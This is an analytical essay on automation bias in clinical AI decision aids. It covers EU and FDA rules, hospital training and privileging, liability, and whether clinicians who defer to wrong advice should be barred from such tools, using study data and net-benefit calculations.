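Hospitals do not yet have to comply with the oversight duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments postponed the deadlines for many high-risk systems. The deadline for a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under existing EU law, which include much diagnostic software, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

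The amendments could also narrow the duty on automation bias. They allow the Commission to limit several articles, including Article 14, for medical devices and some other products if existing product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these exceptions. This power does not cover the hospital's duties under Article 26.

### When decision support counts as a device in the United States

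The FDA regulates medical products and generally leaves the supervision of doctors to others. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
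- It supports health professionals with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- Its purpose includes letting those professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The conditions are law, but the agency's advice on how to meet them is not binding, so developers may choose another approach.

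Software that reads mammograms or X-rays fails the first condition, so it counts as a device even if it explains its results. The fourth condition matters more for software that works from medical records, such as some risk scores or an LLM that reads a doctor's notes.

The FDA bases its reading of the fourth condition partly on automation bias. It reasons that the bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information, so it does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the condition. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, provided the software meets the other conditions. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency treats it as a device.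 By that reasoning, a sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment would probably be a device too.

In its earlier guidance, the FDA counted urgency against software mainly under the third condition. According to the National Law Review, the agency removed most of that language in 2026 and added text about urgency and the level of automation to the fourth condition.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the information the software needs, and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also alert the clinician when data about the current patient are missing or unexpected. This information would supply much of the one-page description that clinicians need.

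An opaque tool might still satisfy these recommendations. The FDA includes machine learning among the methods a developer can summarise. It adds that clearly understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient will help the clinician, but does not plainly require the clinician to be able to trace each output.

The fourth condition also concerns what the developer intends, and clinicians may not review the advice as intended. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test this with users. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians saw explanations that exposed a biased model's fault, but the model's advice still lowered their accuracy. Giving clinicians a way to review the advice is therefore weak protection unless they use it well.

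The FDA has more power over software that does count as a device. It can demand evidence of safety before a company sells the product, and US law lets it restrict a device to people with specific training if safe use requires that. Its guidance on decision support does not impose such a restriction. The rules for newer tools are unsettled. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs.

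### What hospitals ask of their staff

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, could make training close to compulsory, because hospitals depend on accreditation to bill insurers. So far it has instead worked with the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that also includes companies, to publish guidance on the responsible use of AI. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen report in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance recommends training suited to each person's role, documentation for each tool, testing on the hospital's own patients and continued monitoring. None of this was required for accreditation when their article was published in December 2025.

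Small hospitals may struggle to follow the advice. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues expect such hospitals to rely more on vendors' assurances. They cite research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy locally and 44% had checked it for bias. A hospital can't teach its staff a tool's local error rate if it hasn't measured it. Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat these checks. They point out that hospitals rely on state agencies to license doctors, but no comparable agency evaluates AI tools for them.

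The Kansas Health Institute, a non-profit research organisation, has published a detailed model of the rules a hospital can set for itself. Its *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) helps hospitals fill in a policy by choosing from lists of options. It puts sepsis prediction and radiology AI in the highest of three risk tiers. Under this model, staff complete training on AI literacy, data privacy and the hospital's policy before using any tool. For a high-risk tool, they also need training on that product and written authorisation from the chief medical officer or a delegate.

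KHI advises supervisors to introduce high-risk tools only after a new clinician can do the relevant task unaided. A resident, for example, should be able to interpret a basic chest X-ray before relying on software for help. The hospital should repeat training at least when it adopts a new high-risk tool, when an existing tool has a major update and after an incident involving AI.

A signature or a confirming email is enough proof of training, so the hospital would know that a doctor had completed the course but not how that doctor responds to wrong advice. At the authorisation step, a clinical leader has to confirm that the person is ready, and a hospital could add test cases at that point. KHI does not suggest a test of susceptibility or a pass mark.

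KHI's template also covers tools that staff bring themselves. It treats a doctor's paid chatbot subscription as unapproved unless the hospital procured it under a suitable contract, and staff may not use unapproved tools for patient care. Hospitals may struggle to enforce this when doctors use free applications on their own devices, as most of the German trainees did.

### How privileging works

A hospital that wanted firmer control could adapt privileging, the process by which it allows a named clinician to perform a given procedure. The details differ between hospitals and countries. For an American surgeon who wants to operate with a surgical robot, the process typically has five steps:

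1. Application: the surgeon asks for permission to perform specified operations with the robot.
2. Proof of competence: the hospital compares the surgeon's licence, training and past cases with its criteria. Senior medical staff make a recommendation, and the governing board decides.
3. Supervised cases: an experienced colleague observes the surgeon's first operations or reviews them afterwards.
4. Review: the hospital monitors results such as complications and reconsiders the privilege every two or three years.
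5. Withdrawal: if serious concerns arise, other doctors examine the cases. The hospital may then require retraining or supervision, or restrict or remove the privilege, and the surgeon can usually ask for a hearing.

Losing a privilege can damage a doctor's career. American hospitals must report a restriction to a national database if it lasts more than 30 days and results from concerns about the doctor's competence or conduct. A hospital therefore needs good evidence and a fair procedure before it restricts a privilege.

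KHI's written authorisation resembles the first two steps, since a named clinician needs training and a senior doctor's approval for each high-risk tool. It is much simpler than privileging because it requires no formal application to the board and no fixed number of supervised cases. It is unclear whether any hospital has made the use of an AI decision aid a formal privilege.

Supervised cases would be the hardest step to transfer. A colleague watching an operation can judge the surgeon's technique throughout, but a supervisor can see a clinician's susceptibility to automation bias only in informative cases, which made up about one in 15 decisions in the dermatology study. At that rate, ten supervised cases would on average include fewer than one informative case. The supervisor could still check whether the clinician had read the tool's description and examined the patient before accepting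 its advice.

Withdrawing a clinician's access would also depend on how the software works. A hospital might be able to hide a risk score from one doctor, but software that decides which scans the whole department reads first affects every radiologist. Any sanction also has to comply with medical staff rules, employment contracts and state law. KHI recommends that hospitals add peer review of AI use to their staff rules at the next revision if the rules don't already cover it.

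### Who answers for harm?

No general rule makes either the clinician or the software company responsible whenever a tool's advice leads to harm. Palmieri and colleagues write that US courts ask whether doctors and health care organisations took reasonable care, and that respected guidance helps to define what is reasonable. The Joint Commission's advice could therefore matter in court even while it is voluntary. A doctor could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. A hospital that could not afford to follow it would be in a difficult position, although courts may take limited resources into account.

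Suppose a trained doctor had followed the misleadingly low score in the fictional sepsis case. If the doctor had learned that the score relied on heart rate and had seen the beta-blocker on the woman's drug chart, they would struggle to argue that following the score was reasonable. The training record could then count against the doctor by showing that they knew about the weakness. The doctor would have a stronger defence if nothing in the woman's condition or notes contradicted the score and the tool had a good record with similar patients.

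The patient might also have a claim against the hospital. An employer is often liable for the negligence of its staff, and a hospital may have been negligent itself if it chose the tool carelessly or failed to pass on a known limitation. The manufacturer could be liable for a defective product or an inadequate warning, but it would probably argue that the doctor made the final decision. Claims against software companies may become easier in Europe because a 2024 EU directive treats software as a product for liability purposes. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

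A doctor who overrides a tool's correct advice is not automatically negligent. A court would ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the doctor knew at the time, and whether it caused the harm. A doctor who recorded a specific finding that contradicted the tool would be in a better position than an emergency doctor who always disregarded the computer's reading of a heart tracing.

A doctor who wrongly overrides the software may be easier to criticise afterwards than one who wrongly accepts its advice. The records can show that a doctor rejected the right answer, but they may not show that a doctor who accepted a wrong answer had the right one in mind first. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore push doctors to accept advice they doubt, which would work against their training.

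Hospitals and professional groups disagree with some developers about how to divide responsibility, but their own positions are not entirely consistent. Under KHI's model policy, clinicians remain responsible for every decision about a patient's care, whatever the AI suggests. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups were lobbying in response to the FDA's August paper, and their request does not change who is liable today.

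## Should clinicians who cannot resist undue influence be barred from these tools?

A hospital should bar a clinician from a decision aid only if that clinician's patients would do better without it. Patients will seldom do better without an accurate tool, even if their clinician follows every suggestion, because that clinician also follows all the right ones. A less accurate tool can justify barring the clinician, but it may then be unsuitable for most of the staff.

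### The case for exclusion

Nobody seems to have published a full argument for barring individual clinicians because they give in to wrong advice. The argument below is a reconstruction that uses premises from several authors, none of whom draws this conclusion.

Patients are owed a decision-maker who can catch errors. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the work of the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who finds that clinicians using medical AI most often have the role of correcting it, by checking for errors, adjusting for the particular situation and looking for bias. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that clinicians must be able to justify the evidence they rely on, because they are responsible for fitting it to the individual patient. A woman who agrees to an operation on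 her doctor's recommendation reasonably assumes that the doctor has considered whether it might be a mistake. If the doctor would have recommended whatever the software suggested, the patient is mistaken about who made the decision.

A clinician who always defers to a tool provides no real oversight. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) write that software sold as decision support can become "decision substitution" when no clinician could assess its recommendation in the time available. A clinician who never questions recommendations produces the same result with any tool. Suppose a tool is wrong about 5 patients in 100. A clinician who catches four of every five mistakes lets one through, while a clinician who always defers lets through all five. If the hospital has promised that a person checks the software, it is breaking that promise to the second clinician's patients.

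Such deference can also harm other clinicians' patients, because a doctor who never disagrees with a tool has no faults to report. If a sepsis score underestimates the risk for people on beta-blockers, for example, a doctor who notices can report the fault, and the hospital can warn everyone.

Medicine already restricts what clinicians may do according to their competence. A surgeon can lose the privilege to perform one operation and continue with others. Barring a radiologist from one decision aid seems milder, since the radiologist could still read every scan.

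Yu and colleagues come closest to proposing an individual test for access. Since they found no reliable way to predict whom AI would help, they suggest measuring each radiologist's response to the tool, on cases like those the hospital sees, before deciding whether to provide it. Because the test would measure the overall change in accuracy, a susceptible radiologist would pass if they gained more from the tool's right answers than they lost from its wrong ones.

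### Do this clinician's patients do better with the tool?

Two measures, RAIR and RSR, are enough for a rough answer. RAIR is the share of initially wrong answers that a clinician corrects after receiving right advice. RSR is the share of initially right answers that the clinician keeps after receiving wrong advice.

- Net benefit = (cases with tool right, clinician wrong) × RAIR × benefit − (cases with tool wrong, clinician right) × (1 − RSR) × harm

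Here "benefit" is the value of correcting one mistake, and "harm" is the damage done by one harmful reversal. Barring a clinician makes sense if the result is negative.

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected 110 of the 171 wrong answers that CORA's advice could have fixed, and abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that it contradicted. Taking CORA away from the whole group would have been better only if abandoning a right answer did more than about 6.5 times as much harm as correcting a wrong one did good.

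If the physicians had followed every wrong suggestion, they would have lost at most 48 right answers and still made 110 corrections. Excluding them would then have been better only if a harmful reversal did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a correction did good. Even this is pessimistic, because physicians who accepted all the wrong advice would probably have accepted more of the right advice too. If they had followed every suggestion, they would have made 171 corrections, and the threshold would have been about 3.6.

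A dermatologist who abandons a correct diagnosis of melanoma may do harm that far outweighs the benefit of correcting a choice of skin cream. A hospital therefore needs to know which mistakes its clinicians make as well as how many.

These figures pool 46 physicians, so they do not show that CORA helped each of them, and one physician's accuracy fell. The formula also leaves out six cases in which a physician abandoned a right answer that CORA had agreed with. Adding them to the 48 possible losses would lower the threshold from 2.3 to about 2.0. Physicians might also have made some of the 110 corrections on a second look without CORA, and excluding those would lower the threshold further.

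The same formula can support barring clinicians when the tool is less accurate. Suppose clinicians working alone are right in about 70% of cases, the tool is right in about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, only the tool would be right in 18 and only the clinician in 28. The table shows right answers gained and lost per 100 cases, giving corrections and harmful reversals equal weight.

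| | CORA | Less accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician with the average RAIR and RSR from the dermatology study | 14.9 gained, 2.3 lost (net gain of 12.6) | 11.6 gained, 9.9 lost (net gain of 1.7) |
| Clinician who follows every suggestion | 23.2 gained, 6.5 lost (net gain of 16.7) | 18 gained, 28 lost (net loss of 10) |

A clinician who follows every suggestion is exactly as accurate as the tool. That clinician's patients gain from CORA but would do better if the hospital withheld the less accurate tool. But even the average clinician gains very little from the less accurate tool, and that gain disappears if a harmful reversal is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a correction is good, so the hospital should ask whether anyone ought to use it. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes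 a scheme that would license the software itself. A hospital committee would set the software's local privileges, monitor its results and be able to deactivate it. Deactivating a poor tool would also protect the patients of clinicians who could have passed a test of susceptibility.

Wrong predictions can make clinicians' treatment choices less accurate. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked hospital clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for acute respiratory failure. The software predicted the same three causes as in the Michigan group's earlier experiment. Treatment accuracy was 50% when clinicians saw a set of predictions that were nearly all wrong, compared with 62% when clinicians worked without AI.

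Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, although the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups. Suppose right predictions raised everyone's accuracy by 3 points, which is an invented figure. A tool that was right 80% of the time would then slightly raise physicians' overall accuracy and lower that of the other clinicians. If right predictions instead raised the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 5 points, the tool would help them too. A hospital that measured only how clinicians respond to wrong advice could therefore bar people whom the tool helps.

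Whether barring a clinician helps patients also depends on the clinician's own skill. If a dermatologist who is right 95% of the time alone starts to copy CORA, their accuracy falls to CORA's 87.5%. A dermatologist who is right 60% of the time alone would improve to 87.5% by doing the same. Both have an RSR of zero, but barring them from using CORA would help only the first dermatologist's patients.

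### Who would lose access?

A bar based on susceptibility would fall mainly on junior and less specialised staff, who lost more accuracy in most of the experiments when the advice was wrong. They may also benefit most from the tools. A 2026 review, *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, found that trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists generally improved more with AI than experts did, mostly because they missed fewer fractures. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review of cancer imaging, describes a study of 18 readers in which those with less than five years' experience became about as good at finding lung nodules with AI as those with ten or more.

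Yu and colleagues found no such pattern among radiologists, and the cancer review warns that many of its experience groups contained a single reader. Junior staff as a group probably gain from good tools, but a hospital can't assume that a particular junior radiologist will.

Yu and colleagues also found that the radiologists who were most accurate alone were generally still the most accurate with AI. If a hospital bars a weak radiologist from the software, that radiologist will still be reading patients' scans, but without any help. Patients would benefit more if the hospital improved the radiologist's reading or added a second reader.

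The loss of help to patients is a stronger objection to a bar than unfairness to junior clinicians. No clinician has a right to use a program in a way that harms patients, and trainees already accept limits on what they may do alone. A restriction is reasonable if it is temporary and the trainee knows how to get it lifted. It becomes hard to defend if a junior doctor must work a night shift with neither the tool nor a senior colleague to ask.

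Errors in testing would make a ban more harmful, since a short test fails many adequate clinicians. With a tool as good as CORA, each clinician barred by mistake could get about 13 fewer answers right in every 100 cases. A clinician with a low reliance score may also use the tool well in ways the score doesn't measure, which is one reason Sivaraman and colleagues warn against designing tools to improve such scores.

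A different objection is that the problem lies less in individuals than in how hospitals use these tools. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, write that "nearly everyone is an imperfect user of AI" and recommend redesigning software to prompt people to think. According to The Regulatory Review, Price expects clinicians to know more about AI as medical schools teach it, but he thinks automation bias will still cloud their judgment under pressure. If he is right, a hospital that barred its most susceptible clinicians would still depend on people who sometimes follow wrong advice.

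Incentives can also make deference look like a personal failing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means extra documentation, a conversation to reassure the patient and possible liability if the tool turns out to be right. A doctor may therefore order the biopsy without believing the tool. The article argues that making clinicians the final safeguard shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and barring doctors who defer would shift it further.

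These points are good reasons to fix the software and the incentives first, but they do not show that all clinicians are equally at risk. A clinician who keeps only one in ten correct answers when a tool gives wrong advice is much more dangerous with a poor tool than one who keeps eight in ten. Hospitals also cannot expect such clinicians to withdraw voluntarily. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI were associated with its misleading influence, yet the clinicians denied in interviews that it had misled them.

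### Is it wrong to defer to a tool that is usually right?

The physicians in the dermatology study would have given more right answers by copying CORA every time than they did with its help. Deferring to a more accurate tool may therefore not be a fault. Philosophers have discussed the closely related question of whether a good record justifies relying on a tool whose answers nobody can explain.

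Holm calls the two main positions the Validation View and the Explanation View. According to the Validation View, clinicians may use an opaque tool's output if the tool has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and devices. The Explanation View requires that the clinician also be told why the tool gave that output.

Supporters of validation point out that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) quote his warning that a blanket preference for simpler models, without assurance of some offsetting benefit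 to patients, is "simply a lethal prejudice".

Hatherley and colleagues reply that the benefit of an accurate output depends on what clinicians do with it. Clinicians may ignore a tool they do not understand, or misread its output. A less accurate tool that they can interpret might therefore lead to better care. If so, a prejudice in favor of accuracy could lead to patients' deaths.

Under the net-benefit formula, this disagreement depends on whether understanding a tool improves how clinicians respond to its advice. Suppose clinicians are right 70% of the time alone, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. If an opaque tool is right 90% of the time and they respond to it as physicians did to CORA, with an RAIR of 64% and an RSR of 65%, they would gain about 15 right answers per 100 cases. Now suppose an interpretable tool is right only 85% of the time. If understanding it raised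 RAIR to 75% and RSR to 80%, they would gain about 17. If it changed neither rate, they would gain fewer than 13, and London's warning would apply. Explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model in the Michigan group's earlier experiment, so the improvement is not a safe assumption.

The comparison with drugs also implies a demanding standard of validation. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, which a test of software on stored scans cannot do. To meet the same standard, a tool would have to improve patients' care when ordinary clinicians used it, including those who defer to it too much. Holm quotes some supporters of the Validation View who ask for this kind of evidence.

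Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients make together. In an example he borrows, an opaque tool ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can describe the side effects and the tool's record of accuracy, but not why this operation should work better for her than the alternatives, so she lacks information she needs to decide. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some other decisions. His argument is persuasive for a choice between treatments, but less so for finding a fracture on an X-ray, where the patient's values do not affect the answer.

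Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, take a position between these two. They doubt that explanations solve the problem, because if a second program explains the first, someone must then establish that the second can be trusted. They argue that a reliable process gives a doctor good reason to believe an output even if nobody can trace how the software produced it. But they deny that this is enough to justify acting on the output, because the doctor must still consider what would be desirable for the patient. For example, a doctor may have good reason not to treat a slow-growing cancer that software has correctly detected in a frail man of 90.

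Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, value transparency because it lets doctors learn from disagreeing with a tool. In their example, a doctor prefers one treatment and a transparent tool recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns of a genetic disposition she had overlooked and changes her mind. With an opaque tool she might have reached the same decision by deferring, but the tool would not have pointed her to the genetic disposition. Lim and colleagues consider this one reason to prefer transparent tools, though an opaque tool's greater accuracy might outweigh it.

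Neither of the two main views supports barring only susceptible clinicians. If an explanation is necessary, no clinician should rely on an opaque tool for the decisions in question, however well they resist wrong advice. If validation is enough, a clinician who follows a validated tool has done nothing wrong, as long as the patient resembles those in the validation studies and the clinician has no contrary evidence. Durán and Jongsma's position gives more support to exclusion, since a clinician who turns every output into an order skips the deliberation they require. But skipping deliberation can harm a patient even when the tool's answer is right, so a test that counts harmful reversals would not detect the problem.

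If a hospital concludes that following the tool is the best policy for some task, it should write that into its rules and stop presenting the clinician as an independent check. It would also need to show that the tool is safe enough without that check.

### Less drastic measures

Hiding the tool's doubtful predictions seems a reasonable compromise between full access and none. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 134 of the 259 clinicians in their experiment. When a prediction was likely to mislead, the software withheld it and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones to make the test more realistic. A tool in clinical use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

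| On the predictions likely to mislead | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions present but left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Conditions absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the extra missed treatment, which can be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure. When the software showed no prediction, clinicians may have assumed that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. They might have done better on these conditions without the software, but a complete bar would also have deprived them of its help with other conditions.

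Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision support before and by 12 points among those who had not. The experienced users regained all 9 points, while the others regained only 3. Familiarity with such tools may have helped, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so the difference could have another cause.

Delaying the advice until the clinician has answered is easy to arrange but gives limited protection. The harmful reversals in the dermatology study happened even though every physician had answered first. The hospital can also use the recorded answer to decide when to call in a second reader.

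Lim and colleagues cite a proposal by Kempt and Nagel that another practitioner should resolve any disagreement between a doctor and an AI system. This rule does not help if a clinician sees the advice first and always defers, because no disagreement appears. If the software records the clinician's answer beforehand, it can send the case to a colleague whenever the clinician drops that answer in favour of the tool's. In the dermatology study, a colleague would have reviewed at least 127 of the 736 decisions, including 17 harmful reversals. Seven or eight reviews for each harmful reversal may be practical for suspected cancers but not for every rash. The colleague should judge the case before seeing the tool's answer, or the same advice may mislead both of them.

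Supervised use is stricter, because a senior clinician reviews every decision made with the tool. It suits trainees, whose work senior clinicians often check anyway. It can also catch cases in which the trainee and the tool made the same mistake from the start, which a second reader who reviews only changed answers would never see. The main drawback is the time it takes the supervisor.

A hospital can also limit what a clinician uses the tool for. Janhonen and colleagues propose matching the role of AI to the task. For some tasks it would only do automated monitoring, while for others it would offer several possible diagnoses and leave the interpretation to the clinician. The role could also be matched to the individual clinician. A radiologist who overlooks cancers when the software marks nothing could complete and record a full reading, then use the software only to add findings. False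 alarms could still mislead the radiologist, so this would work best where an extra test does little harm.

Changes to the display would affect every clinician without singling anyone out. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke suggest, for instance, that software estimating a patient's chance of surviving a year could show the physician a few brief questions or a checklist. Their evidence comes largely from other settings, such as online privacy choices, and they call for research on clinical tools.

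Retraining is worth offering before a hospital restricts anyone. But nobody has shown that it protects clinicians from wrong advice, so completing a course should not restore access automatically. The clinician should take a new test with different cases and a mix of right and wrong advice. Some scores would rise even without retraining because of regression to the mean, so a small improvement would not prove that the training worked.

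Barring a clinician from a tool remains defensible if they keep following it even though their own judgment is more accurate, colleagues use the same tool well, and closer supervision has failed or is unavailable. The bar should cover only the tool and task for which the hospital has evidence, and should include a date for retesting. The hospital should also check the clinician's unaided results, because the tool may have been correcting mistakes that nobody noticed.
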